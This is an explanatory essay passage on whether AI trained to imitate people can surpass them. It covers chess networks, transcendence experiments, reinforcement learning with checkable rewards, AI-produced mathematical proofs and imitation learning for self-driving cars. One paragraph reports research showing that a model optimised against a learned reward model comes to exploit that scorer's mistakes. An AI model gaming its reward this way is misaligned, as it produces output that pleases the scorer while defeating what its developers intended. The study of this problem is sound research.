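
At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 network. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score more than 90% against them. At high temperature, the networks lost their advantage over the players they were trained on, as the theory predicts.

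Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on an average move, but by more than five on some moves. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its sources. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, which left fewer errors for a vote to correct. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 differ by more than random slips. Lichess gives every newcomer a rating of 1500, so the successful networks went from weak to ordinary. If the explanation is right, voting helps least near the top of human ability,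 where a superintelligence would need the most help. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Pooling what different people know

Voting only removes errors from answers that people already give. It doesn't explain how a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky, which few of the people it learned from could do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two more ways a model can outperform its sources. The paper calls voting "skill denoising". In "skill selection", the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In "skill generalization", it combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

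To test all three, they built an artificial world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people and places with invented ones, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. They simulated experts who each believed some true claims and some false ones, and had them write short paragraphs. After training a language model on the paragraphs, they had it finish sentences about the facts.

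In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. The model got over 80% right at the lowest temperature, but stayed close to the experts' 20% when it sampled answers at the probabilities it had learned. About 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer is usually the most common one even without a majority.

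Skill selection can work even without a low temperature. The proof that a faithful copy can't outperform the people it copies assumes that everyone contributes equally on every subject, and skill selection breaks that assumption. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each writes nine-tenths of the text about their own field, a faithful copy gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the questions right in each field, and so 84% on the whole test. If they wrote equally about both fields, the copy would score 60%.

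Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts, this kind of transcendence is possible only if the expert who knows more about a subject tends to write more about it. In their experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 fields. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. In real life, the condition sometimes fails. Cunningham points out that a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer.

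Skill generalization was much harder. One expert might know where a singer was born, and another might know who is mayor of that town, but neither could name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both steps. On questions where no single expert knew both steps, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple method that guesses from which words usually go together. Stating the single facts in more varied wording raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. This turns the problem back into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knows.

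### Predicting people and being one

The theorems treat the experts' choices as something to reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, has argued that this understates what the training demands, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as in the example of the two primes.

His other examples are less artificial. To predict the results section of a scientific paper perfectly, a model would have to predict how the experiment came out. A writer may spend hours on a verse that the model has to predict word by word. People also make mistakes, and a model scores better in training if it predicts which ones. It can do this without being prone to those mistakes, just as an actress can guess exactly where a clumsy character will slip without being clumsy herself. Yudkowsky concludes that training keeps rewarding greater ability even after the model is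 as capable as the people who wrote the text.

Critics accept that conclusion but reject some of his reasoning, especially the claim that the task is harder than being a person. Brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding the whole observable universe, yet nobody concludes that brains are unlimited. People are also rewarded for guessing lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. What a system learns depends on its size, its data and how easily it can improve, so a model may never learn to predict the rare passages that demand genius. The easiest way for it to predict a person's regular mistakes may even be to go through the same faulty reasoning.

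The critics are right that the difficulty of a task doesn't show how well a system will perform it. But imitation training doesn't have to stop improving a model at human level, because nothing in the −log *p* penalty changes at that point.

Language models have surpassed people at predicting text, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in passages from the web. The people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 (2020) was right 56% of the time. Even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so some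 of it may have come from the awkward way that models split words.

The result confirms that writing text and predicting it are different skills, but it doesn't show that the small model was capable in any other way. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have won through wider general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

### Getting more out of a predictor

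If a superhuman predictor is asked to continue a text by an ordinary scientist, the best prediction is what an ordinary scientist would write, so a brilliant answer would count as an error. A model could therefore contain knowledge that no person has and not show it in conversation.

Cunningham suggests how a model trained only to copy people could still outperform them. Imagine a model trained on records of the night sky that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the astronomers' mistaken answer, because people would answer that way. But if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the true position, because that is what the records would contain. This could work if the model has better starting assumptions (priors) than people about which patterns are likely. Simple statistical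 formulas have beaten experts at some clinical judgements since the 1950s, but Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people for this reason.

A study published the next year comes close to one. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) took 200 summaries of recent experiments and changed the main result in a copy of each. It asked 171 neuroscientists which version was real, and counted as each language model's answer the version whose words the model predicted better. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Among the fifth of human answers that came from those who rated themselves most expert on the topic, 66.2% were right.

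Versions of the models without conversational training did better than the chatbot versions, so imitation alone was enough to outperform the specialists. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, which means they were using the description of the background and methods. Luo and colleagues also checked for memorised summaries and found no sign of them. The same cases tended to be hard for all the models, but these were mostly not the cases that people found hard, so the models weren't just reproducing experts' guesses. Since someone had to write the false versions, small signs of editing may have helped the models. Choosing between two results is also much easier than thinking of the experiment. But the test does concern the outcomes of real research, and the models did better on it than the specialists.

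Cunningham also adds an argument about tacit knowledge, which Denning says no machine can have because nobody knows how to encode it. Cunningham argues that nobody needs to encode it, because a network can learn it from people's judgments. People can often tell whether a text is persuasive without being able to explain why or write a persuasive one themselves. A network that learns to predict their judgments has absorbed whatever they relied on, and a program can then search for the text they would judge most persuasive. He sees image generators as an example, since far more people can recognise a good picture than can paint one. His example from text is weaker evidence that a system trained only to copy people can outperform them. People preferred a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, but its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on human ratings, and the human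 writers may not have had the same goals as the raters.

### Ideas that nobody has written down

The systems described so far had material to work from, such as right answers mixed in with wrong ones, both halves of a combined fact, or thousands of earlier experiments. Major discoveries may have to be made without such material. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He grants that language models are good at induction and getting good at deduction, but argues that they have no mechanism for abduction. His main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which Einstein developed when very little data suggested it was needed. Zahavy expects models that simulate the physical world to help, so his objection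 is to language models rather than to machines in general.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more mechanical reason for a limit. In its example, a program learns an Atari game by practice, with a learning rule that changes its internal numbers over a million rounds. A second network learns to predict every move the program makes during this training, and developers then freeze the second network's numbers. It may play like the first program did at any stage of training, but to keep improving in the same way, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's numbers without changing its own. Byrnes thinks a language model can similarly imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not the process by which people spend years building a field that is absent from its training data.

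Byrnes proposes training a model on text from which all linear algebra has been removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read and asking it to make progress on new problems. He is confident that it would fail, because every sentence in the books depends on concepts the model hasn't learned. One reader answered that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them step by step, which gets around the limit on how much it can work out at once. Byrnes replied that the model would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment, and Byrnes says his argument doesn't rule out language models leading to superintelligence.

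Some researchers have run smaller tests of this kind with "vintage" models, which learn only from old text. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed a single line of code, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In its best result, it took a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Vintage models improved slowly as they got larger.

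Results in physics have been no better. In *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, 张 recounts that Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it experiments that led to modern physics. To explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers failed.

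These failures fit what Zahavy and Byrnes expect, but they are weak evidence about larger models. Scanning old books introduces errors, and Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30% as efficiently from ordinary scanned text as from text that people have typed out. Discovering general relativity is also a very hard test, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to do it. The models' successes should be treated with caution too, because later facts leak into the training data. Levine and colleagues' model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

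Models trained only to copy people have clearly outperformed the best of their sources when those sources made different mistakes or when knowledge was spread among many people. The margin can be large. The model trained on experts who knew 20% got over 80% right. Such models have outperformed everyone at once only in small ways, such as combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The neuroscience study compared models with experts as a group, so it doesn't show that they would beat the best person on each question. No such model has yet been shown to invent a major theory or build a new field, though no one has proved that one can't.

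## What changes when training goes beyond copying?

The proof that a faithful copy can't beat its best source covers systems trained only to copy. Developers also train today's leading systems with reinforcement learning, so the proof does not apply to them.

### Go, with human games and without

The difference first became famous in Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network was first trained on about 30 million positions from people's games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The network then played earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the winning side's moves. The improved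 network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a person would choose that move about once in ten thousand times.

AlphaGo learned a lot from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and let it start with random moves.

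In each position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability *p* for every legal move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and gives more of them to moves that keep turning out well. The share of simulations that a move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess *p*. The program picks its move according to π, and at the end of the game the rules determine the result *z*. Training then lowers this penalty, along with a small term that discourages very large numbers in the network:

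(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The second part is the same kind of penalty that trains a language model, so in a sense AlphaGo Zero was copying too. But it copied its own search, which was stronger than the network alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move works and spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability from 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess and explores the promising lines further, which produces an even better target for the network to copy.

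After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught network played better. Since the two networks differed only in what they learned from, the comparison is a very direct test of whether human examples set a ceiling on performance.

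Go suits the method unusually well, though. The rules are exact, a computer can easily play out millions of games, and the winner is always clear.

### Problems that a program can mark

Developers of language models found a partial substitute for the rules of Go. They used problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or code that has to pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in January 2025. To make its model R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a network trained to predict the next token, gave it problems without worked solutions, and used a program to mark its answers.

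In each round, the model writes several complete attempts at the same problem. The marking program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, apart from a small reward for using the right format. The training program then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, up to a limit each round. Nobody shows the model how to reason, and any reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the same score.

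On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its own work more often, although the training score did not reward checking. It had examples to draw on, because the text it had already learned from is full of people checking their work.

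With this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the average. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already solves some problems occasionally, which is why some researchers suspect that it adds no ability and only makes rare successes common.

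### Does practice add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of solving it at least once.

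On a hypothetical test of ten problems, a model has a 10% chance of solving each one per attempt before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, its average score has risen from 10% to 54%. With nine or more attempts, the original model solves more problems on average than the trained one. With a hundred, it solves practically all ten, while the trained model solves only six. Training has made this model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

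Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and usually passed them when both had dozens or hundreds. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the original models already had a fair chance of producing. In these experiments, practice did not extend the range of problems a model could solve, but training it to copy a stronger model's written reasoning did.

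One objection is that pass@*k* rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if another language model judged that the reasoning was right too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on recent AIME exams however many attempts both models had. But guessing can't be the whole explanation for Yue and colleagues' result. They read some of the solutions themselves and found sound reasoning, and a model can't pass a set of programming tests by luck.

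Another objection is that the early experiments stopped too soon. For *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had reported.

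The most informative experiment, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first taught a model a set of invented functions that rearrange or alter strings of letters. The model then practised, by reinforcement learning, on problems that apply one function to the output of another. It learned to handle new pairs of functions and longer chains than any it had practised on. Its ability to chain steps also carried over to a different type of puzzle, as long as it already knew the single steps there. Next-token training on correct solutions to the same problems produced none of these improvements. In Abreu and colleagues' artificial world, the models trained only to copy had also done worst at combining separate pieces of knowledge.

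*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a way to train a model on problems where all its attempts fail. On some families of programming problems, the starting model never produced a working program, so it learned nothing from an all-or-nothing score. When the researchers first gave partial credit for each test passed, the model improved slowly for a long time and then jumped to nearly perfect accuracy. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) helps explain why the results of such experiments differ. In tests on artificial arithmetic problems, practice extended a model's range only when the problems were just beyond what it could already do. The model became more consistent by practicing problems it had mastered, but learned nothing from problems far out of reach.

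Yue and colleagues were therefore right about the training they examined, but their finding doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. It also matters less when a program can check the answers. If a model produces a correct proof once in ten thousand attempts and a proof checker can identify it, the model and the checker together can prove the theorem. Developers can then train the model on that proof, making it more likely to produce the next, harder one, much as AlphaGo Zero's search gave its network better moves to copy.

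### A copy that has stopped learning

Reinforcement learning changes a network's internal numbers, but developers normally freeze them before release. Byrnes argues that a frozen network can't copy the process of learning. His examples are an Atari program and AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess.

Byrnes proposes an experiment in which AlphaZero trains at chess until its rating reaches 2500, about that of a human grandmaster, and then stops. An ordinary network trains on the complete record of AlphaZero's improvement, starting from its first random moves. This second network is then frozen and prompted to continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any person. Byrnes is sure that the frozen network could not do this, although AlphaZero could reach 3500 by playing more games.

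One reply is that a language model can write the process out. It could note down a position, list the likely moves and replies, correct its estimate of who is winning and carry that forward, which is roughly what AlphaZero's search does, though nobody has run the chess experiment. But the version of this proposal that improves indefinitely also uses the corrected estimates to update the network's weights. Byrnes doesn't object to that, because he fully expects some method other than pure copying to produce open-ended learning.

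This is the best available objection to frozen language models. It doesn't support the claim that machines will never exceed people, because the example depends on a machine that went from random moves to superhuman chess without a teacher. Developers can also partly avoid the problem by training a new model on what the last one found, although this is slower and more expensive than learning during use.

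### Where no program can mark the answer

Practice of this kind needs a way to score each attempt, and nobody has a program that can tell whether a peace treaty will hold or a novel is any good. In the natural sciences, scoring an attempt may take a laboratory and several months. Matt Pines, who runs the start-up Physical Superintelligence, says in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* that a physical prediction, unlike a proof, has to hold up in an experiment.

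Developers can train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the score, but the first model may then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, so this kind of score can improve a model, but only up to a point.

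Sutton's remark that mathematics is a special case is therefore somewhat persuasive. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding. In the experiments on invented functions, a skill practised on one puzzle carried over to another, which gives some reason to expect wider benefits, but a program could check the answers to both puzzles.

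### Proofs that nobody had written

The claim that AI can only repeat what people have written is easiest to test in mathematics, because an open problem has no published solution to repeat. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026, and two from November show especially clearly how people and machines divided the work.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. It is about polynomials in many variables, each 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when only that variable flips. The conjecture was that a polynomial of degree *d* and variance *V* always has a variable whose influence is at least a fixed power of *V*/*d*. Earlier bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as *d* grew. Turturean (2026) proves a bound of (*V*/*d*)^7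 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. An ordinary computer can therefore approximate a quantum algorithm's answer to a yes-or-no question on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit, without reading vastly more of the input than the quantum algorithm does.

David Turturean, who works at Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built and ran a system of many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. Some copies searched the literature, some proposed or tested ideas, and some supervised the others. Turturean writes that the mathematical statements in the paper "were produced by AI models". The first complete proof, with an exponent of 22, appeared on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The copies then built on their own intermediate results to lower the exponent to 11 and finally to 7. A model also wrote the first draft of the paper,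 which Turturean edited. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the published conjecture, as Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) points out, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it is given.

Four researchers at MIT and Stanford traced every main step of the proof to earlier work that it extends (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*). Much of the argument uses fractional certificates, which mathematicians had studied for years. A fractional certificate gives each bit of an input a weight, chosen so that changing the function's value by a given amount requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least that amount. The central new step is an inequality showing that if the certificates' total weights are small on average, some variable must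 be influential. A weaker inequality, based on the largest total weight, already followed from known results, but it isn't enough to prove the conjecture. Blanc and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of the average version, even in its simplest case.

The model also couldn't have just carried out a plan it had read. Two mathematicians, Lovett and Zhang, had published a plan for proving the conjecture, but Turturean's paper includes a counterexample to its main step as they stated it.

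Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck, but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, a model had produced the mathematics and the first draft of a paper proving the conjecture. According to UA.News, Aaronson accepts the proof, though he says he does not fully understand it.

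Opinions about the Riemann hypothesis went out of date even faster. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Claude had tried to prove it and failed, although Anthropic says the attempt produced a new related result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November.

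Alpöge contributed more mathematical direction than Turturean did. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work in which he steered the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, and International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports from his notes that Claude suggested making the chain's length equal to the square root of a quantity *X*. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The day after the release, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through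 several independent checkers, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument. Pintz (2026), in *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, has since used one of the result's consequences to derive a new theorem about a large class of related functions.

A machine can write a long proof in Lean without doing original mathematics. In another project, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Anthropic says people supplied no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were largely formalising known work. Claude had no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to translate. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof without AI, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still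 working through the draft. If it is right, a person could reach the goal too, which would make Claude's proof weaker evidence that machines have overtaken the best mathematicians, but Claude still would not have taken its proof from a published one.

These results refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people have written. A critic can still say that AI only recombines what people have written, and some cases fit that description. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes one in which specialists had always begun with the same few moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields but nobody had tried on the problem. Experts had to work out what its poor write-up meant, but the mathematician Terence Tao credits it with a new way of thinking about large numbers. Human mathematicians also make discoveries by recombining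 known ideas, so even if AI only recombines, that doesn't imply a low limit on what it can achieve.

The proofs don't show which part of the training made them possible. The systems that found them combined prediction of human text with reinforcement learning, many attempts and a checker, and nobody has repeated the work with one of these removed. The models themselves clearly matter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls giving GPT 5.5 a problem he had left open in 2016, about how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when the players must win many copies of it at once. The model made little progress, but about a month later OpenAI sent him a solution.

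They also don't settle whether AI can build a new field rather than solve a problem in an existing one. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. But Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

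Byrnes has suggested that if other people can read a result and understand it at once, it has not really departed from the training data, however new it is. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof does poorly on this test, since four specialists could soon explain it in terms of known ideas. The Riemann proof does better, since no human yet fully understands it, according to the Fields medallist James Maynard in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That may be because it contains new concepts, or only because it is 17 million lines long, and mathematicians won't know which until someone can explain it in a way people can follow.

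## Why did cars trained to copy drivers go wrong, and what fixed them?

New proofs in mathematics bear on whether a machine can outdo its sources, but the other worry about copying is that a machine can't cope with situations its sources don't cover. That worry was justified for cars that learn by behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, and a pioneer of the method raised it himself.

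Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain hardly any views from anywhere else. If a network trained on those recordings steers a little too far left, the camera shows the road from a position that is rare in the data. The network's next choice is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong choice can take the car still further left. Engineers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those a system encounters in use, but here the car's own driving causes the shift. More recordings of careful driving do little to help, because they mostly add views from the middle of the lane.

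### A warning from 1989

Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse picture from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. After about half an hour of training, it could follow a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Other groups at the university had needed many months to do about as well with conventional programming.

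Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, rather than on a human's driving. The right answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the training covered getting back to the centre as well as staying there. He hoped to train the network next while a person drove, but saw that it would then lose the examples of getting back to the centre. The network, he wrote, "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving, but also how to recover". His later paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how ALVINN learned from a human driver in under five minutes.

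### How quickly mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad compounding error can get. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, and each costs between 0, for no harm, and 1, for the worst possible harm. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses differently from the expert, measured in the situations that arise when the expert drives. Then:

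network's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *T*²ε

The square appears because the first mistake can come at any of *T* decisions, and it may spoil all the later ones, up to nearly *T* of them.

A program that steers five times a second makes *T* = 1,000 decisions in 200 seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, its expected extra cost would be at most *T*ε = 1 if mistakes had no after-effects. The bound allows *T*²ε = 1,000, which is the maximum possible total cost for 1,000 decisions, so it rules nothing out. It is more informative for a drive of 100 decisions, where it limits the extra cost to 10 out of a possible 100.

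A real car may do much better than the worst-case bound. Even if the first mistake always ruined the rest of the drive, the expected number of ruined decisions out of 1,000 would be about 368. For a car that steered back straight after each slip, it would be close to 1. Nobody can tell from ε which kind of car they have, because ε measures the network only where the expert drives, and the outcome depends on what the network does elsewhere. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the harm does grow with the square of the number of decisions, so the square in the bound is not just an artefact of a loose proof.

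### Letting the learner drive

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's answer was DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which also collects training data from situations the network gets into when it drives. Like behaviour cloning, it starts by training a network to copy recordings of an expert. Then the network drives, the expert states the right action for each situation it got into, and the researchers add these answers to the data. They train a new network on the enlarged collection and repeat the cycle. This is still imitation, since the expert is the only teacher, but the network now learns what the expert would do after the network's own mistakes.

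Under certain assumptions, the extra cost then grows only in proportion to *T*. Leaving out a small constant, the bound is:

network's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *uT*ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the network itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always recover from a wrong choice at an added cost of 5 or less, the extra cost in the earlier example would be at most 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5.

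This result depends on its assumptions. If a mistake can send the car over a cliff, no expert can recover from it, so *u* may be as large as *T* and the bound again grows with the square of *T*. The network must also be able to achieve a low error rate across all the situations it encounters, and the number of training rounds the proof requires grows with *T*.

Ross and colleagues tried the method in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. Plain copying did not improve as the human expert supplied more laps, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. They also tried the method in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A network that copied the program often got stuck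 against an obstacle, because the recordings did not show how to get free. Networks trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but then learned to get free.

The method is risky on public roads because a partly trained network has to get into trouble before the expert can say what it should have done.

### When plain copying is enough

Theorists have since found that plain copying can do better than the *T*² bound suggests, but also far worse. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied copying with the −log *p* penalty used to train language models, instead of a simple count of disagreements with the expert. They showed that the network's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to *T*, as with DAgger, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent that behaviour. This is partly because a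 longer demonstration contains more examples, so ε tends to shrink as *T* grows.

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network that outputs one is nearly always slightly off, whereas a network that picks from a short list of moves can match the expert exactly most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert acts smoothly and the expert's own control makes disturbances die away. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, for example, a deviation of one millimetre would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. When the system is unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand, in some cases no method that learns only from fixed recordings can avoid exponential growth. With a finite list of choices,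 such as the tokens of a text, the growth is at most polynomial, meaning that it stays below some fixed power of the number of steps.

These are also worst cases, and they apply to particular ways of learning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. One is to have the network output several actions at a time, which are all carried out before it receives new input. The other is to collect demonstrations that stray from the expert's usual path, which is close to what Pomerleau asked for.

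### Invented mistakes, practice and simulation

Engineers at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google, had the same problem on a much larger scale. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reports that 30 million examples were not enough for behaviour cloning to handle complex driving, even though separate programs made the task easier by interpreting the sensors and carrying out the network's plan.

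The researchers altered recorded drives to add mistakes to the training data, creating situations such as a car leaving the road or about to hit something. They also added penalties for undesirable events and an incentive to make progress, so the network was no longer trained only to match the driver. The resulting system handled complex situations in simulation and also drove a real car.

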